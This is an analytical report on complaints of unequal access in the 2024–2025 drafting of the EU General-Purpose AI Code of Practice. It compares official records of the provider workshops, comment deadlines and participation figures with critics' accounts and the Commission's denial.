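# Complaints about unequal access in the drafting of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

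## How the Code was drafted and what the law said about who takes part

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025. NGOs, academics and copyright holders complained that the companies had separate meetings with the drafters while everyone else had short deadlines and little chance to speak. The Commission denied favouring anyone.

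### What the Code is for and what signing does

The Code adds detail to the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets out the duties of model providers in general terms. These providers are companies that develop general-purpose AI models and place them on the EU market. Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation, pass information to businesses that build products on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. Their providers must evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, secure the models against attack and report serious incidents. According to the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), which opened the drafting to applicants,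 the Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

These articles do not specify how much testing is enough or how a training crawler should treat a website whose owner objects. The Code supplies that detail in twelve commitments. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters address all providers, while its Safety and Security chapter addresses only those whose models carry systemic risk.

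A provider that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. Signatories can rely on the Code to show compliance. On the day the Code was published, the European Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. A company that opts out of one chapter loses the benefit of signing for the duties in that chapter.

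Signing the Code does not give a company a presumption of compliance, which would oblige the authorities to treat it as compliant until someone showed otherwise. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and rule out a presumption of conformity. That presumption comes only with a harmonised standard, a technical norm that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Some commentary overstates the Code's legal effect, including MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, a critical essay on a media-law website, which says signatories have a presumption of compliance.

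The amendment also shortened the approval procedure. Under the original Article 56, the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, assessed whether a code covered the duties adequately. The Commission could then approve the code and give it "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, a formal decision that member states can block. The 2026 law removed the implementing act, so providers can rely on a code once it has a positive assessment.

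This makes the providers' consent valuable to the Commission. If the large providers sign, the AI Office can check them against one text. If they refuse, it has to judge each company's method separately, and the Code goes unused. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, called the signatures of all major providers an important step in implementing the Act and noted that Meta had refused. Twenty-six companies signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, while xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter. In its call at the start of the process, the AI Office had promised providers a chance to state at the closing plenary whether they expected to use the Code.

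The Commission could also put pressure on providers. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, Article 56(9) allowed it to impose common rules by implementing act, and providers would probably have had less say in those. The Commission wanted providers to sign the code, which gave it a motive to listen closely to them, but that does not establish that the drafters gave way to them.

### What Article 56 permits and what it leaves open

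Only the third paragraph of Article 56 deals with who helps to draw up a code. It provides that the AI Office "may invite all providers of general-purpose AI models", along with national authorities, to participate. It also provides that civil society organisations, industry, academia and other stakeholders "may support the process". The other stakeholders include independent experts and downstream providers, which are businesses that build someone else's model into their own systems.

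The difference between "participate" and "support" looks deliberate. Anyone defending a larger role for model providers can cite it, and can add that Articles 53 and 55 bind only providers and that providers know their own technology best. The matching passage of the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 116* page, makes a similar distinction. All providers "could be invited", whereas the AI Office "could, where appropriate, consult with civil society organisations". The stated purpose of collaborating and consulting more widely is for codes to reflect the state of the art and a diverse set of perspectives.

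However, the words "may" and "could" create options rather than duties. Paragraph 3 does not require the AI Office to give each group equal time or equal access to the drafters, and it neither requires nor forbids separate meetings with providers. It sets no rules on speaking time, comment periods or minutes, and it does not define "support".

The AI Office attributed somewhat more to Article 56 than it contains. Its call invited providers to workshops of their own as the "main addressees" of the Code "following Article 56". The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), a notice from October, repeated the argument that providers were the main addressees and therefore had the opportunity to discuss the content in workshops. The phrase "main addressees" does not occur in Article 56, but it is a fair description, since paragraph 7 provides for inviting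 only model providers to adhere to a code. Holding separate workshops for them was the AI Office's own procedural choice, which the law allowed but did not require.

Critics have also overstated what Article 56 says. A MediaLaws essay attributes to it a call for "involvement of all interested parties", but those words do not appear in the article, which the essay reproduces in full. The nearest provision is paragraph 4, under which the AI Office and the Board "shall aim to ensure" that codes take "due account" of the needs of all interested parties, including people affected by AI.

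Paragraph 4 is the complainants' strongest legal basis, because "shall" is mandatory. But the duty is to aim at a result, and that result concerns the content of the finished code. Drafters could in principle meet the duty by weighing all written comments fairly, even if they met only some of the commenters in person. They could also give every group identical access and still fail the duty by producing a text that neglected the people whom AI models affect. It is therefore hard to establish a breach of Article 56 from unequal access alone. The complaint is mainly about fairness, and it gains legal weight only if the finished text shows that the drafters did not take due account of some interests.

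Outsiders cannot check why the negotiators chose "participate" for one group and "support" for the others, because the codes of practice first appeared in the final negotiations between the institutions, for which there is no public record. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models; lawmakers added them after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Neither the Council nor the Parliament had proposed codes of practice in its own position. The codes probably go back to a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy asked for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. When the European Union reopened Article 56 in 2026, it replaced paragraph 6 but kept the wording of paragraph 3, which therefore also applies to any revision of the Code.

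### Who appointed whom

The European Commission set up the AI Office as one of its units in January 2024. The Office designed the procedure, decided who was eligible, selected the drafters and gave them legal advice. It also took part in assessing the result, and it now supervises the companies that signed. The Commission called the Office's role "pivotal" on its page about the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

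The largest body was the plenary, which consisted of all the participants whom the AI Office admitted. Organisations had to appear in the EU's Transparency Register, the public list of lobbying organisations, and the other conditions differed by group:

- Model providers and other companies needed existing or planned operations in the EU.
- NGOs and rightsholders' organisations needed a presence in the EU, a legitimate interest and proof that they represented a wider group. The AI Office encouraged individual rightsholders to work through such an organisation.
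- Academics and independent experts needed relevant expertise but no presence in the EU, and they took part as individuals.

The European Commission counted nearly 1,000 attendees at the first meeting (*The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place*, 2024). It cited more than 1,000 stakeholders when the Code was published, and Marcelin and Apraxine give its figure for the first round of drafting as nearly 1,400 participants. By any of these counts, model providers were a small minority in the plenary.

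Participants could join one or more of four working groups. The AI Office chose each group's leaders from volunteers. A Commission notice reposted by IEU Monitoring (2024) lists all 13 leaders. This report calls them "the chairs", although most were vice-chairs.

| Working group | Subject | Chairs and vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright-related rules | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert, Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
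| 2 | Identifying and assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald, Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3 | Technical measures to mitigate systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4 | Internal risk management and governance of providers | Marietje Schaake, Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

The chairs were unpaid. Under the call, they could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and they had to declare any interests when they applied. Most had a background in computer science or AI governance, but the two responsible for copyright, Peukert and Castets-Renard, are law professors. Seven of the 13 worked or studied at universities in the United States, Britain or Canada, and MediaLaws lists this among the objections to the process. This objection is about the AI Office's choice of chairs rather than unequal access to them.

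The chairs' power matters more for the dispute. Under the call, plenary participants were to look for common ground, and the chairs were to "synthesise" their comments into successive drafts. But the plenary did not vote on the text, and the chairs could adopt a rule that many participants opposed. A participant's influence therefore depended on persuading the chairs, in writing or in person, which is why access to them became so contentious. The arrangement also gave providers less formal control than companies have elsewhere in EU law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, for example, associations representing the companies concerned prepare their own codes of conduct and submit them to the authorities for approval.

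The chairs had no role in writing the template for the training-content summary, a document of great interest to rightsholders. Article 56 lists the summary's level of detail among the issues for codes of practice, but the AI Office wrote the template itself and asked the Code's participants only for feedback. The template binds every provider, whether or not it has signed the Code.

Member states followed the drafting through the AI Board, and the chairs also met a working group of the European Parliament. Neither the member states nor the working group had much capacity to steer the text. The Board's subgroup on general-purpose AI began work only in late 2024, when the drafting was already under way.

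### Timeline

The Act set the deadline for the Code at nine months after the Act entered into force. Drafting ran more than two months past that deadline, even though the second draft came only five weeks after the first.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office opens a public consultation, which draws almost 430 submissions, and calls for participants and chairs |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
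| 25 August 2024 | Applications to join the plenary close |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary; the AI Office presents the chairs |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | The Act's deadline for the Code passes without a final text |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final Code |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission and the AI Board publish their assessments that the Code is adequate |
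| 2 August 2025 | The duties of model providers begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin |

The last two dates affected the bargaining. The final Code appeared only about three weeks before providers' duties took effect, so the Commission would have had little time to write common rules if the companies had rejected it. Providers had a year in which the duties applied but the AI Office could not enforce them. For models already on the market when the duties took effect, that period lasts until 2 August 2027. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes AI in some regulated products, but did not delay enforcement against model providers.

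## What official records show about access and time to comment

On 11 October 2024 the AI Office announced on the European Commission's website that model providers would meet the chairs in all four drafting rounds, in addition to the working group meetings open to the whole plenary. It said the provider meetings were justified because providers are the Code's main addressees, and it set the first workshop for 23 October.

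The European Commission (2024) described the workshops in its July invitation to take part and promised minutes for all plenary participants. Organisations that applied to join could therefore know from the start that providers would have an extra channel.

### The provider workshops

The chairs were to lead the workshops and ask guiding questions, for instance about what providers had written in the public consultation. The discussions took place under Chatham House rules, which let participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who else was there. The AI Office committed to writing "high-level" minutes for all plenary participants, some of whom later said they never received any. Even complete minutes of this kind would have had limited use, because a rightsholder could have learned from them that providers objected to a copyright measure but not which company did.

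Anyone could answer the public consultation, but only providers had a workshop with the chairs before there was a text. This is the clearest inequality in the official record. The workshop took place three weeks before the first draft appeared, while the working groups met to discuss that draft only from 18 November. According to the European Commission's press release *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs based the draft on both the consultation and the provider workshop.

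The AI Office's reason does support consulting providers separately on some points, such as what a test costs or whether a crawler can follow a given instruction. Separate workshops also made it easier for companies to be heard than in a plenary where others outnumbered them. In CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, a Washington think tank's analysis written after the second draft, Laura Caroli put industry at roughly 20 percent of participants and warned that a code drawn up "against" industry would have no legitimacy.

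But neither argument explains why other participants could not listen, or why they had no comparable meeting before the first draft. Trade secrets are an unlikely explanation, since competing providers attended the same workshops.

The table below compares what the European AI Office offered each group. It combines the Office's call for participants, the timeline on the European Commission's process page and the notices for each draft. The July 2025 dates come from *GPAI launch 2 August 2025* (Frank, 2025), a set of slides from the law firm Taylor Wessing.

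| Stage | Model providers | Other plenary participants | Member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first draft | Public consultation, opening plenary, workshop on 23 October 2024 | Public consultation, opening plenary | Involvement through the AI Board |
| First draft | Working groups, written comments, workshop | Working groups, written comments | Working groups, written comments, presentations by the chairs on 27 November and 10 December |
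| Second draft | Working groups, written comments, workshops in the week of 20 January 2025 | Working groups, written comments | Working groups, written comments, a meeting with the chairs in late January |
| Third draft | Working groups, written comments, workshops in the week of 24 March | Working groups, written comments, planned workshops for civil society and downstream industry | Working groups, written comments, dedicated workshops |
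| Final text | Workshop on 2 July, closing event on 3 July | Closing event on 3 July | AI Board meeting on 30 June |

All plenary participants, around 1,000 people, could attend the working groups, but that was too many for everyone to speak. For the first round, the organisers planned to invite a "balanced set of stakeholders" to make oral remarks, according to the European Commission's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The others could ask the chairs questions and take part interactively, including through polls.

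The extra workshops for civil society and downstream industry came late in the drafting. The chairs' plan for them first appears in the European Commission's notice *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), dated 11 March, when only one drafting round remained. On 29 March, the AI Office's timeline specified the week of the provider workshops but gave no date for the extra ones.

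### How long participants had to comment

| Round | Opened | Closed | Calendar days | Working days | Submissions reported by the chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation before drafting | 30 July 2024 | 18 September 2024 | 50 | 36 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024, noon | 14 | 10 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 | 16 | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 | 13 | No separate figure |

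These counts exclude the opening day and include the deadline. The working-day count for the second draft also excludes Christmas Day, 26 December and New Year's Day. Other national holidays would lower some of the working-day counts further.

The consultation was the longest round. The AI Office extended the deadline from 10 to 18 September, according to a notice in the submission by Homo Digitalis (2024), a Greek digital-rights group. But much of the consultation fell in August, and there was no draft to comment on yet.

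The call had offered two weeks for written comments on the drafts, and the AI Office gave at least that long each time. Providers had the same deadlines as everyone else. Any inequality came from what people could do in that time, which depended on their staff and their other access.

The first round of comments lasted ten working days. The working groups and the plenary met on five of them, so people following every group had to write their comments between meetings. The European Commission's long feedback form asked respondents to rate the text of each measure, explain the rating, suggest improvements and propose an indicator of performance. Answers on transparency and copyright could be up to 2,000 characters long, but most answers on systemic risk were limited to 500, or about 80 words. Each organisation could submit only one response, so its contact person first had to collect the views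 of colleagues in different working groups. Respondents could skip questions and attach documents, which eased these limits somewhat.

An organisation that closed from 23 December to 3 January had only nine working days to comment in the second round, although that round looks the most generous on paper. According to the schedule in the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), written comments closed on Wednesday 15 January, before the governance group met on Thursday and the copyright group on Friday. Rightsholders therefore had to submit their written comments before they could question the chairs about the new copyright text, though they could still speak at the meeting if they got a slot. Providers had workshops the following week, after all the groups had met.

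In the third round, the working groups met in the week of 17 March, early enough for participants to draw on the meetings in their written comments, which were due on a Sunday. There was no further round of written comments, although the final Code did not appear until 102 days after that deadline.

The chairs were also short of time, so a comment submitted on time could still get little attention. They had three weeks to review the comments on the first draft and write the second. In the opening statement to the second draft, published by the European Commission, they cited this "short timeframe" as the reason they concentrated on clarifications, essential details and proportionality. With the third draft, they acknowledged that the Code would need additional time for consultation and deliberation.

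### What the participation figures count

The chairs' figures in the table come from the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They are hard to reconcile with the total of more than 1,600 written submissions that the Commission gave after publication. The AI Office gave the same total in a closing message to participants and described it as covering three drafting iterations. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, reproduced the message in its post *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The third draft must have drawn more than 900 submissions if the total counts only comments on the drafts, or more than 480 if it also includes the initial consultation.

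A likely explanation is that the total of 1,600 counts forms rather than contributors. According to correspondence on AsktheEU, a website for requests to EU institutions, the Commission held about 229 general forms and 150 Working Group 2 forms on the second draft, and 158 and 107 respectively on the third. One organisation could therefore fill in more than one form after the first round. The forms on the second draft add up to 379, more than the 336 submissions the chairs reported, and there may have been further forms for the other groups.

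The figures for participants also mix people with organisations. The European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation* (2024) reports almost 1,000 applicants, counting "organisations and individuals" together. The later figure of more than 1,400 participants includes member-state representatives. An organisation could have representatives in several working groups but submit only one answer on the first draft. The 354 answers therefore don't show that about two thirds of the participants stayed silent.

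Caroli's estimate for industry has a similar weakness because she did not specify whether she counted people or organisations. Her category also includes downstream businesses and open-source developers, so her estimate does not give the providers' share.

The AI Office counted 18 working group meetings and plenaries for all stakeholder categories, while the Commission cited feedback from 40 workshops. If the 40 include the 18, at least 22 meetings were for some groups only. The totals do not break those meetings down by group.

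### Who saw the final text in July 2025

On 27 June 2025 two news outlets reported that the Commission would meet providers the following week. *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would see the final version of the Code on 2 July. The Commission was also using the meeting to win signatures. An internal document cited in *EU Commission to stage workshop in effort to push companies to sign* (Kroet, 2025) listed the "benefits of signing the Code" as an agenda item.

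Groups other than providers also got a presentation. Frank's slides list an AI Board meeting on 30 June and a joint closing event on 3 July. Electron Libre's *AI Act*, an article in a French trade publication, reports that nearly a thousand people attended the final plenary, including rightsholders, civil society and researchers. Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published*, a post by a cultural network that belonged to the copyright working group, also mentions a final plenary.

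It is less certain that either audience saw the complete text. Bertuzzi and Kroet wrote before the meetings took place. *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*, an article from the civil-society project CADE, was also written beforehand and said the completed Code was expected at a two-day event, including previously undisclosed copyright provisions. Frank's slides of 8 July summarise the main commitments and changes but do not reproduce the Code's wording, and Electron Libre reported that the plenary did not meet expectations. The evidence indicates that providers had their own session a day before other participants, and that everyone could read the full Code on 10 July.

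A one-day lead is small, though it would matter more if providers could still obtain changes in the final week. Frank's summary lists the copyright measures on third-party datasets as "to be re-considered", so part of the text may still have been open. But the summary is a lawyer's notes on a presentation, and its wording may be imprecise.

### The request for documents

In December 2025 the researcher Mateus Carvalho asked the Commission for documents showing who took part in the drafting and what they contributed. His request on AsktheEU, case 2025/6472, covered participant lists for each round, survey results and consultation responses about systemic risk. It also covered the tasks of two consultancies that supported the drafting.

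The Commission registered the request on 8 December, which gave it until 8 January to reply. It extended the deadline to 29 January 2026 and missed that date as well. On 10 February it asked Carvalho to specify his objective and narrow the request to 15 documents.

Carvalho objected that this limit of fifteen documents had no specific basis in EU legislation or case law. His revised list named about 1,000 documents, mostly feedback forms, plus any of the 427 consultation responses that dealt with systemic risk. The limit would have given him less than two percent of these. But his request was very broad, and by his account the Commission had been proposing the same limit in other cases. Neither the delay nor the limit is good evidence that the Commission was protecting the providers.

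The list includes minutes of five workshops, so the Commission appears to have kept minutes, whether or not it sent them to participants. The four rounds of provider workshops in the AI Office's timeline and the July meeting also add up to five, but Carvalho's list does not identify the workshops, so the match may be a coincidence.

The Commission later sent three messages with six, two and nine attachments. The messages do not name the attached documents, so the correspondence does not show whether the Commission released the minutes.

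### Later consultations

The AI Office ran the drafting of its next code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, more openly. The first workshops, on 17 and 18 November 2025, brought AI providers together with civil society, academics and industry associations. According to the European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025), the public could download the minutes of all three meetings and a list of participants. Digital Watch's *European Commission advances AI transparency code under EU AI Act* describes another round of mixed meetings before the third and final draft.

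So mixed workshops and public minutes were feasible. But the comparison is not exact, because the labelling rules also cover businesses that publish deepfakes or AI-generated text, which makes it harder to single out one group as the main one the rules apply to. Holding mixed workshops also doesn't rule out separate meetings with companies.

The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board, has a more formal balance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that at the forum's second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members elected one co-chair for commercial views and one for non-commercial views. Complaints about the Code cannot explain that design, because Article 67 of the Act already required the forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests before drafting of the Code began. The Commission's report on the labelling code workshops gives no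 reason for the change in practice.

The AI Office intends to review the General-Purpose AI Code at least every two years, which suggests a first review in mid-2027. It has said it may propose a "streamlined process" for updates but hasn't specified who would take part. Meanwhile, the signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Its stated job is to help apply the Code consistently, not to revise it, but its members will have had regular contact with the AI Office by the time a revision starts. The taskforce's rules of procedure and membership are public, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

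### How much weight a comment received

Dates and totals don't show how much a comment influenced the Code, or whether a single conversation influenced the chairs more than a hundred forms did. The AI Office treated the feedback forms as confidential, and the Chatham House rules concealed who said what in the workshops. In its call, the Office promised only that the Code would reflect submissions "as far as possible".

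Frank's summary of the July presentation does not attribute the two changes below to any workshop, submitted form or group of participants. One change suits companies, because providers no longer had to use the official documentation form if they recorded the same information elsewhere. The chairs also undertook to clarify how providers should follow up rightsholders' complaints, which suits the rightsholders. Each change could equally have come from the chairs' own reading of the Act.

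## What participants reported and how the Commission and chairs replied

Official notices give the dates and formats of meetings, but only participants can say who got to speak and whether promised documents arrived. The most detailed account is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published with the German organisation LobbyControl on 30 April 2025. The two groups concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting and used them to weaken the Code.

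### The investigation and its limits

Both groups campaign against corporate influence on politics. They drew on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers, which matter mainly for the separate question of whether companies changed the text. The report names five interviewees from four organisations with an interest in the Code:

- Article 19, which defends freedom of expression
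- the European Writers' Council, a federation of authors' organisations
- Pour Demain, a think tank
- the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI

It also quotes civil society representatives who asked for anonymity.

The authors don't disclose how many people they interviewed or how they found them, and they quote no interviewee from a model provider. They asked the Commission and the AI Office for comment and had received no reply by publication, but they mention no attempt to reach the chairs. The interviews are good evidence that some participants had the experiences they describe, but weak evidence of how common those experiences were.

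### Who got into the provider workshops

Fifteen US companies were on the reported list of organisations invited to the provider workshops, nearly half of those listed. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. An invitation does not prove that a company attended. The American share also reflects where most large developers are based, and the list included European companies such as Mistral and Silo AI. The workshops favoured providers over everyone else, but the list is not evidence that the AI Office preferred American companies to European ones.

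Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, objecting that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Corporate Europe Observatory called this a superficial reading, but the figures in its report support Google's claim as far as numbers of participants are concerned. The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. If 15 companies were nearly half of the invited providers, there were probably a little over 30 providers, or about one in twelve of the approved organisations.

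The plenary did not vote on the text, so time with the chairs mattered more than a group's size, and the providers had more of that time. Google also made its complaint in a meeting with the Commission that other participants did not attend.

Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain was less critical. He told the investigators that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise" because the AI Office included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access to the chairs. His view fits the wording of Article 56 better than the claim that the workshops were improper in themselves, but it does not settle whether the chairs should have offered civil society similar access from the start.

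### Speaking, asking questions and finding allies

Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 described online meetings with no chat function, in which participants could respond to a speaker only with emojis. According to the report, participants could not unmute themselves and had to submit questions beforehand on Slido, a polling platform where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular questions, although unnamed sources said that "controversial questions would sometimes be side-stepped".

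This account sounds very different from the official one. The European Commission wrote that participants "can express comments during each of those meetings", and its notice on the second draft reported that they had given verbal feedback. The two accounts can both be accurate if only people with a speaking slot could speak. Muting everyone else is a normal way to run an online meeting with hundreds of people. But a workshop for about 30 companies leaves far more time for each company, and a company can answer a follow-up question from the chairs. Much of the inequality came from this difference in size and would have existed even if the AI Office had chosen speakers and questions perfectly fairly.

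Ranking questions by votes should have helped large groups such as rightsholders, provided they could coordinate. It did not help the providers, who had few votes. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, said rightsholders could not coordinate because they did not know who else was taking part. She had asked for a full list of individual participants and never received one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards.

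The Commission apparently had a list of participating organisations. After it told Mateus Carvalho which types of documents it held, he named a list of participating organisations and a list of all participants in his revised request on AsktheEU. Data protection might explain why the AI Office withheld the names of individuals, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the names of organisations, which had to be in the public Transparency Register to take part.

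The report also alleges that participants had to apply for speaking slots before seeing the document under discussion. It gives no source or dates for this, and the Commission's notices on the second and third drafts do not mention deadlines for speaking slots.

### Minutes, delays and the complaint to Virkkunen

Unnamed sources told the investigators that participants never received minutes of the provider workshops. In December 2024 the Commission had confirmed that minutes "were taken" and repeated the promise to share them. If it did share them, it could easily refute the complaint by saying when, but its published reply to the investigation did not give a date.

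Another complaint is that the third draft was delayed for nearly a month without any word from the AI Office and then arrived without notice. The Commission had expected the draft in the week of 17 February and published it on 11 March, so the delay was closer to three weeks. The lack of warning matters more than the length of the delay because, according to the report, many NGOs had only one or two people following the whole process, and they could not set aside time for a draft without knowing when it would come.

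The European Writers' Council complained privately to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, calling the drafting a "rushed procedure" and "highly inappropriate". The investigators, who saw the complaint, quote only those words and give no date, so it is unclear which deadlines or drafts the Council meant.

The European Writers' Council published *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) on the day the investigation appeared. In the post, the Council called the procedures flawed and wrote that creators and civil society had been "systematically pushed aside". It also confirmed that Pfister Fetz and the novelist Nina George, who handles the Council's political affairs, had spoken to the investigators. The post shows that the Council stood by its account, but it is not a second source for that account.

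### One workshop for civil society

Civil society organisations had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. Van der Geest said participants learned there that only minor changes were still possible. In her view, the organisers treated civil society's contribution as "secondary at best".

The complaint about timing is the best supported in the investigation, because it matches the Commission's own notice of 11 March. The remark about minor changes has less support, since it comes from one participant. Later events also make it look doubtful as a prediction, because the text was evidently still open to larger changes when civil society had its workshop. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that a group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) protested in July 2025 about "significant changes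 on the final draft". The MEPs objected to the removal of measures on public transparency and to weaker provisions on risk. But Brando Benifei, a member of the group who had helped negotiate the AI Act, also said they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

### Complaints from outside the investigation

Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organisation, left the drafting on 2 April 2025, four weeks before the investigation appeared. It said it left because the draft did not protect the right to information and because the tech industry had "overwhelming influence in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*.

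Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, mainly criticised the Code's content, complaining that it had no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to reliable information, according to De La Feld (2025), in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*. He also said "We have not been heard", but the remarks in the two news reports do not mention a specific meeting, deadline or missing document. The withdrawal shows that one organisation had little confidence left in the process, but it adds little detail about unequal access.

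Organisations that left also gave up little in practice by then, since written comments had closed three days earlier. Others stayed because they feared the Code would become weaker without them. One anonymous representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that by staying they let the organisers "rubber stamp" the result.

Several well-known protests from the same weeks were mainly about content:

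- On 21 March, organisations of journalists, literary translators and writers called the third draft "simplified", "toxic" and "industry-friendly" in a letter to Virkkunen and the AI Board, as the European Federation of Journalists' *Not fit for purpose* (2025) reports.
- A civil society letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), objected that the third draft had made measures on fundamental rights and child sexual abuse material voluntary. The signatories acknowledged the chairs' efforts.
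- On 25 March, MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen that the draft wrongly made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary.

None of these objections is evidence of unequal access, because a group can have as much time with the drafters as anyone else and still lose the argument. Civil society groups also disagreed about the outcome. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, summed up the final text in its subtitle, "Progress Made, But the Real Test Lies Ahead".

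Some complaints concern both the procedure and the result. On 30 July, a coalition of European creators said that months of negotiations had failed to address their main concerns and had favoured the major AI providers, according to the European Federation of Journalists. Their complaint was mostly about the result. The French Senate's *Political Opinion on the General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), which its European affairs committee adopted in May, noted "widespread discontent" and the departure of some participants. The opinion's most specific procedural criticism was that the AI Office had shown stakeholders only fragments of the template for summarising training content instead of a complete draft.

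The legal scholar Martin Ebers argued in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the drafting of the Code rested on Article 56 alone and had no procedural rules, whereas an EU regulation governs how standards bodies write harmonised standards. He also argued that the large number of participants and the short timetable left little room for deliberation or balanced input.

Ebers disagreed with the NGOs about the code's content. He thought the third draft demanded too much of providers, for instance by requiring external evaluators. His criticism of the procedure is more useful because he did not want a stricter code. His claim that the drafting went ahead without input from the European Parliament or oversight by member states is too strong, since the chairs met representatives of both in November and December 2024. But his basic point is sound, because Article 56 sets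 no rules on access that participants could have invoked.

Complaints continued up to publication. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, a researcher at the think tank The Future Society, wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that leading US companies had benefited from bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". They published it on 30 June, two days before the workshop at which providers were due to see the final Code. They cited no source for the claim about access, and may have meant either that workshop or an earlier handover. The MEPs wrote in their July letter that most providers had "reportedly" received the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted. Neither account is first-hand, so neither proves that companies had the complete text before 2 July.

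Even some critics praised parts of the process. Nemitz and Oueslati called the involvement of more than 1,000 stakeholders a "core innovation". *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, reported that some participants applauded the inclusive process but found its speed and technical demands hard to manage. These difficulties affected small organisations most, whether or not anyone intended to favour the companies.

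### The Commission's denial

After the investigation was published, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that "no one received any 'structural favouring' throughout the process" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). He added that everyone had been able to take part equally and "through the same channels".

The European Commission's own records contradict the statement about channels. Seven weeks earlier, in its notice on the third draft, the Commission had offered "dedicated workshops" to model providers and member states but not to the plenary as a whole. Whether anyone received "structural favouring" is harder to check because it depends on what counts as favouring.

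Regnier may have meant the feedback forms and working groups, which were open to everyone. If so, his statement is true but does not address the complaint, which was about the workshops. It is also hard to reconcile with the AI Office's earlier defence that providers deserved their own workshops because the Code is addressed to them. That defence is better because the AI Office acknowledged the difference in access and gave a reason for it.

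After complaints about haste, the AI Office postponed the final text to "prioritise extended feedback cycles as requested by all stakeholders", according to STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a post by an association of academic publishers. However, participants did not get another round of written comments. Goethe University's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*, an article about the copyright co-chair Alexander Peukert, attributes the delay mainly to coordination between the drafters and the Commission's departments. Both reasons may have contributed to the delay.

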